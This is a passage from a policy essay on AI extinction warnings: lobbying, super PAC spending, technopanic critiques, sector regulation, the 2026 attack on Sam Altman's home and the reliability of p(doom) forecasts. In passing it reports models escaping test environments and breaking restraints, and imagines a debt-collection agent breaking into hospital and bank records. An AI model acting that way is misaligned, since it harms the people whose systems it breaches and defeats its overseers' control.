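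Some scholars look for a slower influence in what officials take for granted about the future. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science, calls these shared assumptions sociotechnical imaginaries, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. A government that pictures its cities full of driverless cars, for instance, will build test roads and rewrite insurance law long before the cars work. It then has money and reputations at stake in their arrival. Applying the term to extinction stretches it, since extinction is not a desirable future, but officials can also organise themselves around something they dread.

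In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev applied the idea to government decisions about AI. They compared one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and, from the critics of present harms, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They asked of each text what future society will look like, who wins and who loses, which values matter, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and how much people can still change.

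The three texts call for very different things. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute expects catastrophe unless governments build a worldwide off switch. Andreessen expects abundance as long as regulators stay out of the way. Gebru's institute expects AI to entrench inequality unless the communities it affects get power over it, including the power to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, since each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. They think this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They would rather have regulators try rules on a small scale, record the harms that actually occur, and revise the rules accordingly. They also want injured people to have better ways to complain and get compensation.

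If their charge of determinism covers every warning that something bad will happen unless people act, it also covers flood warnings, so it seems to me too broad to be useful.

The evidence about governments is even thinner. They point out that a 2023 American executive order set duties according to the computing power used in training, and that Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models and catastrophic risks. But they also report that the British institute works on bias and misuse, and that scholars of present harms helped shape the EU's AI Act. They found that policies resemble manifestos, including the critics' own, but they say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers and leave that question to future interviews.

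### How a warning could pay

The argument about company interest is that a firm can help sell its product by calling it lethal. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. A customer who hears that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it can handle office email, and an investor may conclude that it is worth a trillion dollars.

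His own research only partly fits this. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to use commercials mostly to sell convenience. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes one exception, a July 2026 commercial in which Anthropic advertised itself by asking "hard questions" about AI.

Fear of AI could also benefit AI companies by leading to laws that hold back their competitors. If governments license AI as they license drugs, a company with thousands of employees can afford the lawyers and the tests, but a start-up may not be able to. Licensing would be even harder on open models, which anyone can download. Their developers can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer or check how it is used, so a law that requires either would favour companies that don't let people download their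 models. In 2023 The Hindu quoted Anupam Guha, who teaches policy studies in Mumbai, summarising the industry's message as "Leave it to us to make the rules".

Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after Bruce Yandle's 1983 account of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers also liked the laws, because on Sundays drinkers had nobody else to buy from. Andreessen applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay, with worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. He had an interest in the outcome himself, since his firm invests in start-ups that a licence would burden. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which distributes open models and also had something to lose.

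In Yandle's model, the Baptists mean what they say, and a bootlegger could even be a devout Baptist, so showing that a chief executive is truly afraid doesn't refute the model. But it does predict that the companies will support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

### The charge of September 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and people soon asked whether the fear was helping the sale. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reported a discussion among editors of the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models breaking their restraints serve to show off what the models can do, and that investors might value a more dangerous model more highly. She accepted that many of the researchers and executives are probably also frightened. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents were too messy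 to be publicity and looked like the work of companies that did not have full control of their models.

ABC News reported a similar charge from experts and former government evaluators, who thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to win public favour and help write their own safety rules before the elections and the share sales. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down.

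Anthropic's prospectus gave 80 pages to risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These disclosures are poor evidence of marketing, because American companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue over an omission. Anthropic's chief executive talks about disaster in public, so its lawyers could hardly have left out the risk of catastrophe.

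Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter either, because the company had no public share price in September that could show how investors reacted to Coxon's post. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November and later fell closer to $1 trillion.

Coxon is unlikely to be using his warnings to promote AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer, but the pause he wants would presumably reduce its value. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former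 safety researcher at OpenAI, also distanced the safety movement from Anthropic, telling Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply to the charge. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Hinton and Bengio have no major AI company to promote, whereas LeCun runs one worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

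This refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to raise their share prices. It doesn't refute Serazio's claim, because a belief that Amodei held sincerely in 2013 could still have become good for business by 2026. Price and Connelly sensibly suggest ignoring attacks on the motives of people who warn unless those motives bear on whether the advice is credible. By that rule, the independent researchers' warnings keep their full weight, but a company's own warning deserves less, especially when it comes with a proposal for who should write the rules.

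### What the companies did about actual bills

The best evidence for the bootlegger model is from May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. The companies' other lobbying fits the model less well. A month after Altman's testimony, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill with the off-switch requirement. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

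SB 1047 does not fit the model well. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the burden would have fallen on the largest companies and most start-ups would have been exempt. Those companies opposed it, as companies usually oppose rules that cost them money. Some investors and start-ups also opposed it because they feared for the open models they build on.

Anthropic's record is different. It asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, partly by removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, also supported the bill. In 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that made large developers publish their safety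 plans. Anthropic already published such plans, so the bill required little new work from it and would impose the same expense on less careful competitors. This is the kind of incentive Yandle described. But a company that cared only about safety would also have endorsed the bill, so the endorsement alone doesn't show whether Anthropic acted out of self-interest or concern for safety.

This conduct supports a different accusation from Andreessen's. A company can call for regulation in general, get credit for its candour, and then oppose most specific bills. OpenAI's record up to 2025 looks a lot like that. Kayser-Bril makes a related complaint about the pause letter, since none of the executives who signed it paused, and Musk founded xAI that same month. The executives could reply that the letter asked everyone to stop together and that stopping alone would have achieved little.

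The slowdown that Altman and Amodei proposed in September 2026 will be a harder test. Kahn reports that Amodei thinks some coordination between companies would need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how fast to develop their products. Such an agreement could ease the mistrust that keeps them racing, but it would also spare them the expense of competing and might keep newcomers out, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Much would depend on who checks that the companies comply. Amodei has offered to have independent evaluators permanently in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic would choose them.

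Other parts of the industry want no slowdown. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), the head of Nvidia advised developers to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has a commercial interest in fast development.

### Where the political money went

The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions before the midterm elections of November 2026. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors. The Center, a non-profit that works on election law, considers this spending a copy of the cryptocurrency industry's campaign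 against strict oversight.

That total of $180 million includes money from donors who want fewer AI rules and donors who want more. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm as trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who propose them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If the founding pledges were paid, more than half of the $180 million went to the side that wants fewer rules.

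The super PACs' spending may not have achieved much. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the groups were changing tactics because voters of both parties disliked AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans the groups supported lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but didn't mention where some of its own money came from. Candidates lose for many reasons, and these losses don't show that voters were thinking about AI.

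The spending also matters to the distraction hypothesis because much of the US law on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, comes from the states. A super PAC that tries to defeat the sponsors of state AI rules threatens that law more directly than a forecast of extinction, which can threaten it only by taking up people's time. The investors who provided much of this money are also among the people most hostile to the forecasts, which they regard as a pretext for controls that would do more damage than AI.

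## The case that the warnings lead to excessive controls

Like investors, free-market analysts expect fear of AI to produce bad law, and they have said so since 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree for reasons that have little to do with free markets. Politicians who want the United States to stay ahead of China often reach the same conclusion. All of these groups think frightened legislators write broad, rigid rules against harms nobody has seen, and that it would be better for existing regulators and courts to deal with the harms that occur. They agree much less about how strict those regulators should be.

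### The technopanic argument

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe the reaction to AI as a technopanic, an outburst of alarm about a new technology among the public, politicians and academics. Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies technology journalism, and Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation. All three accept that AI can do real harm, but they think appeals to fear push governments into measures that do more harm.

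They begin by arguing that some people gain from making alarming claims about AI. Some companies benefit when their products sound dangerous, as Serazio also argues. Some non-profits benefit too, they argue, because fear brings in donations. Open Philanthropy had by then spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to fight "rogue AI".

Newspapers then amplify the claims. Newsrooms are short of staff and advertising, and frightening stories bring in readers. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that an article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases.

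After enough of these headlines, extreme proposals start to sound reasonable. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in the *Financial Times* that governments outlaw attempts to build "God-like AI" anywhere except in a secure, isolated facility. Two months later the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. Other writers wanted governments to track advanced chips or nationalise supercomputers.

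The last step in the argument is that excessive controls deprive people of a technology's benefits. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors say that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back cheap energy for decades. People also panicked about electricity at first, but legislators let it spread and the fear faded. New York City did act on part of that fear, cutting down unsafe overhead wires after a lineman died in public view in 1889, which is roughly what a good sector regulator would do. City Journal's *The Techlash Is Silly* gives the current example of driverless taxis, which by one estimate are up to 96% less likely than similar human-driven cars to be in a crash that injures someone, but New York's governor withdrew her support for them. A drivers' group cheered her decision, so fear for jobs may explain it better than fear of AI.

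Headlines are strong evidence that extinction warnings were amplified, but the evidence that the warnings changed the law is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that the number of state AI bills rose from about 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. But ChatGPT was also spreading in those months, and the total doesn't separate bills about extinction from bills about deepfakes. Two of the government actions that worry them had more ordinary causes. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and two senators rebuked Meta over the risk of fraud and spam from a leaked model. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals. Britain never built Hogarth's proposed island, and his taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which tests models.

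People who make this case also cite polls. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. It published the second figure in February, a month before the pause letter, so the open letters can't have caused the increase.

The most interesting evidence for this case is a set of interviews with early signers of the pause letter, by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec. Most of the signers did not expect an apocalypse, and many cared more about present problems. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The signers' names still helped the letter get news coverage as a warning about extinction.

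In 2024 the authors expected doomsaying to lose its dominance as people got used to AI. That had not happened by September 2026, when Coxon's post spread widely. They advise policymakers to act on actual harms, not hypothetical ones, and cite the Patriot Act and the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as products of fear. The American drug law of 1938 would satisfy their rule, since it followed real deaths. But anyone who expects the irreversible disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe will reject the rule, even if many past panics were groundless.

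### Resilience and nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years, until owners rearranged whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people in control throughout, and they think forecasters' probabilities are too poorly grounded to guide policy.

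They do worry about people using AI to attack others, and they compare two responses. Nonproliferation means restricting who can build or obtain powerful models, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Resilience means strengthening society's defences so that an attack is less likely to succeed and does less damage if it does.

A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will be a marketer or a thief trying to trick an employee into giving away a password. A rule against writing such emails would block honest users, and a looser rule would let thieves use the model too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the spam filters, browsers and staff training that protect the employee, which also work against emails that people write. To prevent biological attacks, they would have companies that make synthetic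 DNA screen their orders more carefully.

Critics of nonproliferation argue that it would concentrate power, because only a few companies could build the best models and only their researchers could study those models closely enough to find faults. They argue that it would also make society more fragile. If thousands of products run on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if governments have relied on keeping a capability out of circulation, a single leak or a cheaper training method exposes everyone at once, with no defences ready.

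In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that models anyone can download were at most months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer, governments would need to control which models and research anyone may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later dropped the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

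Governments have had more success controlling nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor say this took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors describe the same history as "voluntary", which is hard to reconcile with the use of inspectors. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to monitor large collections of chips, could answer that AI depends on chips as bombs depend on uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control over chips to become less effective as training gets cheaper.

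They support some controls on frontier models, including incident reporting, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements for developers. They also think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Advocates of resilience admit that it has a practical weakness. Congress would have to fund better defences in schools, hospitals and power grids, and many agencies would have to work together, so a legislator who wants resilience may get nothing. A president, by contrast, can restrict a company with one order.

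They also admit that their advice could be dangerous if they are wrong about AI. Letting anyone download powerful models helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but if it isn't, this could release a superintelligence that nobody can recall. Some events since 2025 count against their view. They argued that organisations would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones, but the models that escaped their test environments in 2026 reached outside systems without anyone having trusted them with access. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that a slow start doesn't prove AI will go on behaving like past technologies. The reply still accepts that their policies may be right, since an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary.

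### Competition with China

Someone can believe the forecasts and still oppose controls because of China. Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of AI's "very real downside risks" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, but his priority is pre-emption, a federal law that would override the states' AI laws. In *AI at a Crossroads*, his September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer said a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race. The White House also cited competition with other nations to justify pre-emption in its March 2026 framework, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that supports the policy.

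Competition with China may be a reason not to slow the training of frontier models, but it is a poor reason to override a state law on hiring software, because such a law has little effect on who trains the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a country that uses AI carelessly mostly hurts itself, so countries have no obvious reason to race each other towards lax safety rules. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power stations.

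Advocates of pre-emption answer that fifty sets of definitions and paperwork discourage new companies whatever the laws are about. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that start-ups suffer most from these costs, as critics of licensing also say. This is a reason for one national rule on hiring software, but it doesn't justify overriding the state rules before the national one exists.

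### What sector regulators do well

Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argued for sector-specific regulation in RealClearWorld in February 2026. He would have the Department of Transportation regulate driverless vehicles, the Department of Health and Human Services oversee medical AI, and the Securities and Exchange Commission monitor automated trading. He thinks a single law covering all AI would make no more sense than a single agency for aircraft and drugs. In his view, talk of catastrophe prevents sector-specific regulation because it leaves legislators picturing only AI that destroys everything or AI that saves everything.

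These agencies deal with harms they can already describe and employ people who know the field. Lind (2026) makes the related argument in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so a law about the technology as a whole regulates the wrong thing.

Sector regulators can also learn from how tools perform in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly "predicted" what doctors already knew. A regulator who collects results from hospitals could find this fault, which a test of whether an AI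 system can help make biological weapons would miss.

Rules for one field are easier to adjust, because a change doesn't affect other fields. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators added curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Clear rules can also help a technology spread, as they did for small drones after the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules in 2016.

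Rules for specific sectors can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against calling all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", because software that scans application forms is much less dangerous than software that rejects applicants.

Liability law would cover some of what regulators miss. Thierer told Congress in May 2025 that civil rights law, product recalls and the law on defective products already apply to AI. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, even if no official foresaw the danger. But victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury, and courts could not award damages if AI caused human extinction.

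### What sector regulators miss

A sector regulator, like the FDA in the hospital example, usually gets involved with a general model too late, after the AI company has released it. Fortune's commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that federal agencies lack formal direction and developers lack clear legal duties. It cites a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

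Thierer accepts that someone should oversee AI models themselves, but he objects to California doing it. In his September testimony, he said that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is not a sector regulator, should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give it more money and authority.

AI agents that act on their own across many systems are harder for existing regulators to oversee. Suppose a shop tells its agent to recover an unpaid bill, and the agent breaks into a hospital's records to find the customer's address and then into a bank's to check the customer's balance. The health regulator can question the hospital and the banking regulator can question the bank, but neither supervises the agent or the company that trained it.

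Lind would presumably answer that existing law covers such a break-in. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. He counts her and President Trump as allies, but in the post he quotes, she also wanted "any new efforts" to go alongside enforcement. Prosecution also comes only after the break-in, which may be good enough when an address is stolen but not when a power grid is attacked.

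### Whether they support actual sector rules

Critics suspect that some people praise sector-specific regulation only to argue against frontier-model controls, and oppose actual proposals for sector rules too. This is largely true of the free-market analysts. Thierer wants Congress to override state laws that require audits or impact assessments to detect discrimination by AI. He criticised Colorado's law, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending, and said that any such rules should be federal and follow existing civil rights law. He would let states punish harmful uses after the event and decide how their own police and schools use AI. He is also open to federal transparency rules and more training for agencies. He therefore supports enforcing existing sector rules but is much less enthusiastic about new ones.

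A writer in The Fulcrum objects to fear-driven policy and gives as examples state bans on AI therapy tools and limits on AI companions. These rules cover particular uses of AI and have nothing to do with extinction. Basharzad, an economics researcher, thinks "we should do nothing about AI" until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

The suspicion is unfair to Buccino, who wants mandatory testing before federal agencies buy high-risk AI and would let officials reject systems that fail a bias audit. It is also unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that when people start to use AI in highly consequential ways, "we can and must regulate them". A legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

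A legislator could test the others who say they favor regulating AI by sector by asking which new rule on a specific use they would vote for this year. Anyone who can't name one is defending existing law, which may be reasonable but isn't a proposal to regulate AI by sector.

### The charge that the warnings invite violence

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors listed sympathy for violence among the signs of a technopanic in 2024. The accusation became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The fullest account, an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), alleges that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody reported an injury. Less than 90 minutes later, the man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and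 said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him carrying kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and included a section titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck Altman's home days after the first attack, when the suspect was already in custody.

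He had spent time among people who discuss AI risk. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never held a role in the group or attended its events.

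The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that Andreessen held those who preach an AI apocalypse morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Legal responsibility is doubtful, since American courts generally protect a speaker who does not intend to cause imminent lawbreaking. Another critic asked how anyone who truly believes AI will cause extinction could do no more than write articles. But killing an executive would not stop other companies from building AI, and it would discredit the people asking for laws that might stop them.

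If the document is genuine, fear of extinction was among the attacker's reasons. One attack by a man who may have been psychotic can't show whether the warnings make violence more common. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence rarer by giving frightened people something lawful to do, which is plausible but equally untested. An AI safety advocate quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did not blame the safety community for the attack, but said that it should work continually to prevent radicalisation, because people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to take extreme action. That danger is a reason to condemn violence every time and to choose words carefully, but it would justify withholding the forecasts only if they were too weak to be worth the risk.

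## Are the forecasts reliable enough to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasts are too weak to guide governments, at least when they are given as probabilities. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would want to see the evidence, and that readers should want the same for a 10% chance of extinction from AI. They don't object to researchers making such estimates or companies using them, but they think a government must justify restrictions on what people may build or publish with more than a forecaster's hunch.

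### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still count as one more failed negotiation, which is a closer comparison than any available for extinction by AI.

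A tested causal model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the ones behind the asteroid estimates, and even a correct estimate wouldn't settle whether people would lose control of the AI. Christiano's feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research, is also a causal model, but nobody has tested it up to superintelligence.

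Without frequencies or a model, forecasters rely on judgment and ask to be trusted because of their record. This works for elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, partly because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, and partly because exaggerating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. On a mixture of common and rare events, the exaggeration affects only about one question in a hundred and worsens the score only slightly each time. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the exaggerator is worse under the logarithmic score, a standard rule under which forecasters lose points when something they called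 unlikely happens.

That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, about all kinds of events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to detect exaggeration. But the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk had 172 questions, and most were not about rare disasters, so the objection holds in practice.

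They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles, a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to go too low, but leave these out because they think anyone who wants restrictions carries the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in a debate about liberty, but a reader needs the reasons on both sides to judge whether 5% is too high.

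### What surveys and tournaments found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, with no time frame specified.

A year earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had brought together 169 people. Some were experts in a particular danger, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organisers paid for successful persuasion, but few people changed their minds.

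The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what the panel said between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at a Harvard event who were asked a version of Grace's question.

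| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
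| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added to the question | 40–60% |

The medians leave out most of the disagreement. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, three times their median, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. The Harvard figure mostly reflects self-selection, since the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

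The 3% and 10% in the table are not comparable, so they don't show that experts became more concerned. The 2026 panel's 10% is for a disaster that most people would survive, and it applies only if AI matches or beats the best humans by 2030. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites, in which more than half of AI researchers gave at least 10%, is a better comparison with the 2023 survey, though it had a different sample.

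Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. But the researchers who know those ideas best often studied them because they were already worried.

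Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably reproduce published human estimates, so a legislator's aide who consults several of them will find a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar worry about people, that published medians would anchor their later forecasts.

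### How the short-term predictions turned out

Extinction forecasts can't be scored, but the people who made them also predicted events whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

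Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if governments used any of the tournament's figures, they should use the superforecasters'. These results weaken that advice, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Four AI tests are a small sample, especially since scores on them tend to rise together, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Participants' accuracy also had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw.

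More worried forecasters have a mixed record too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. Their median forecast for the best AI's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They did worse at predicting what AI would do in the world, which is what extinction depends on. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks to "high", which it did. They also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

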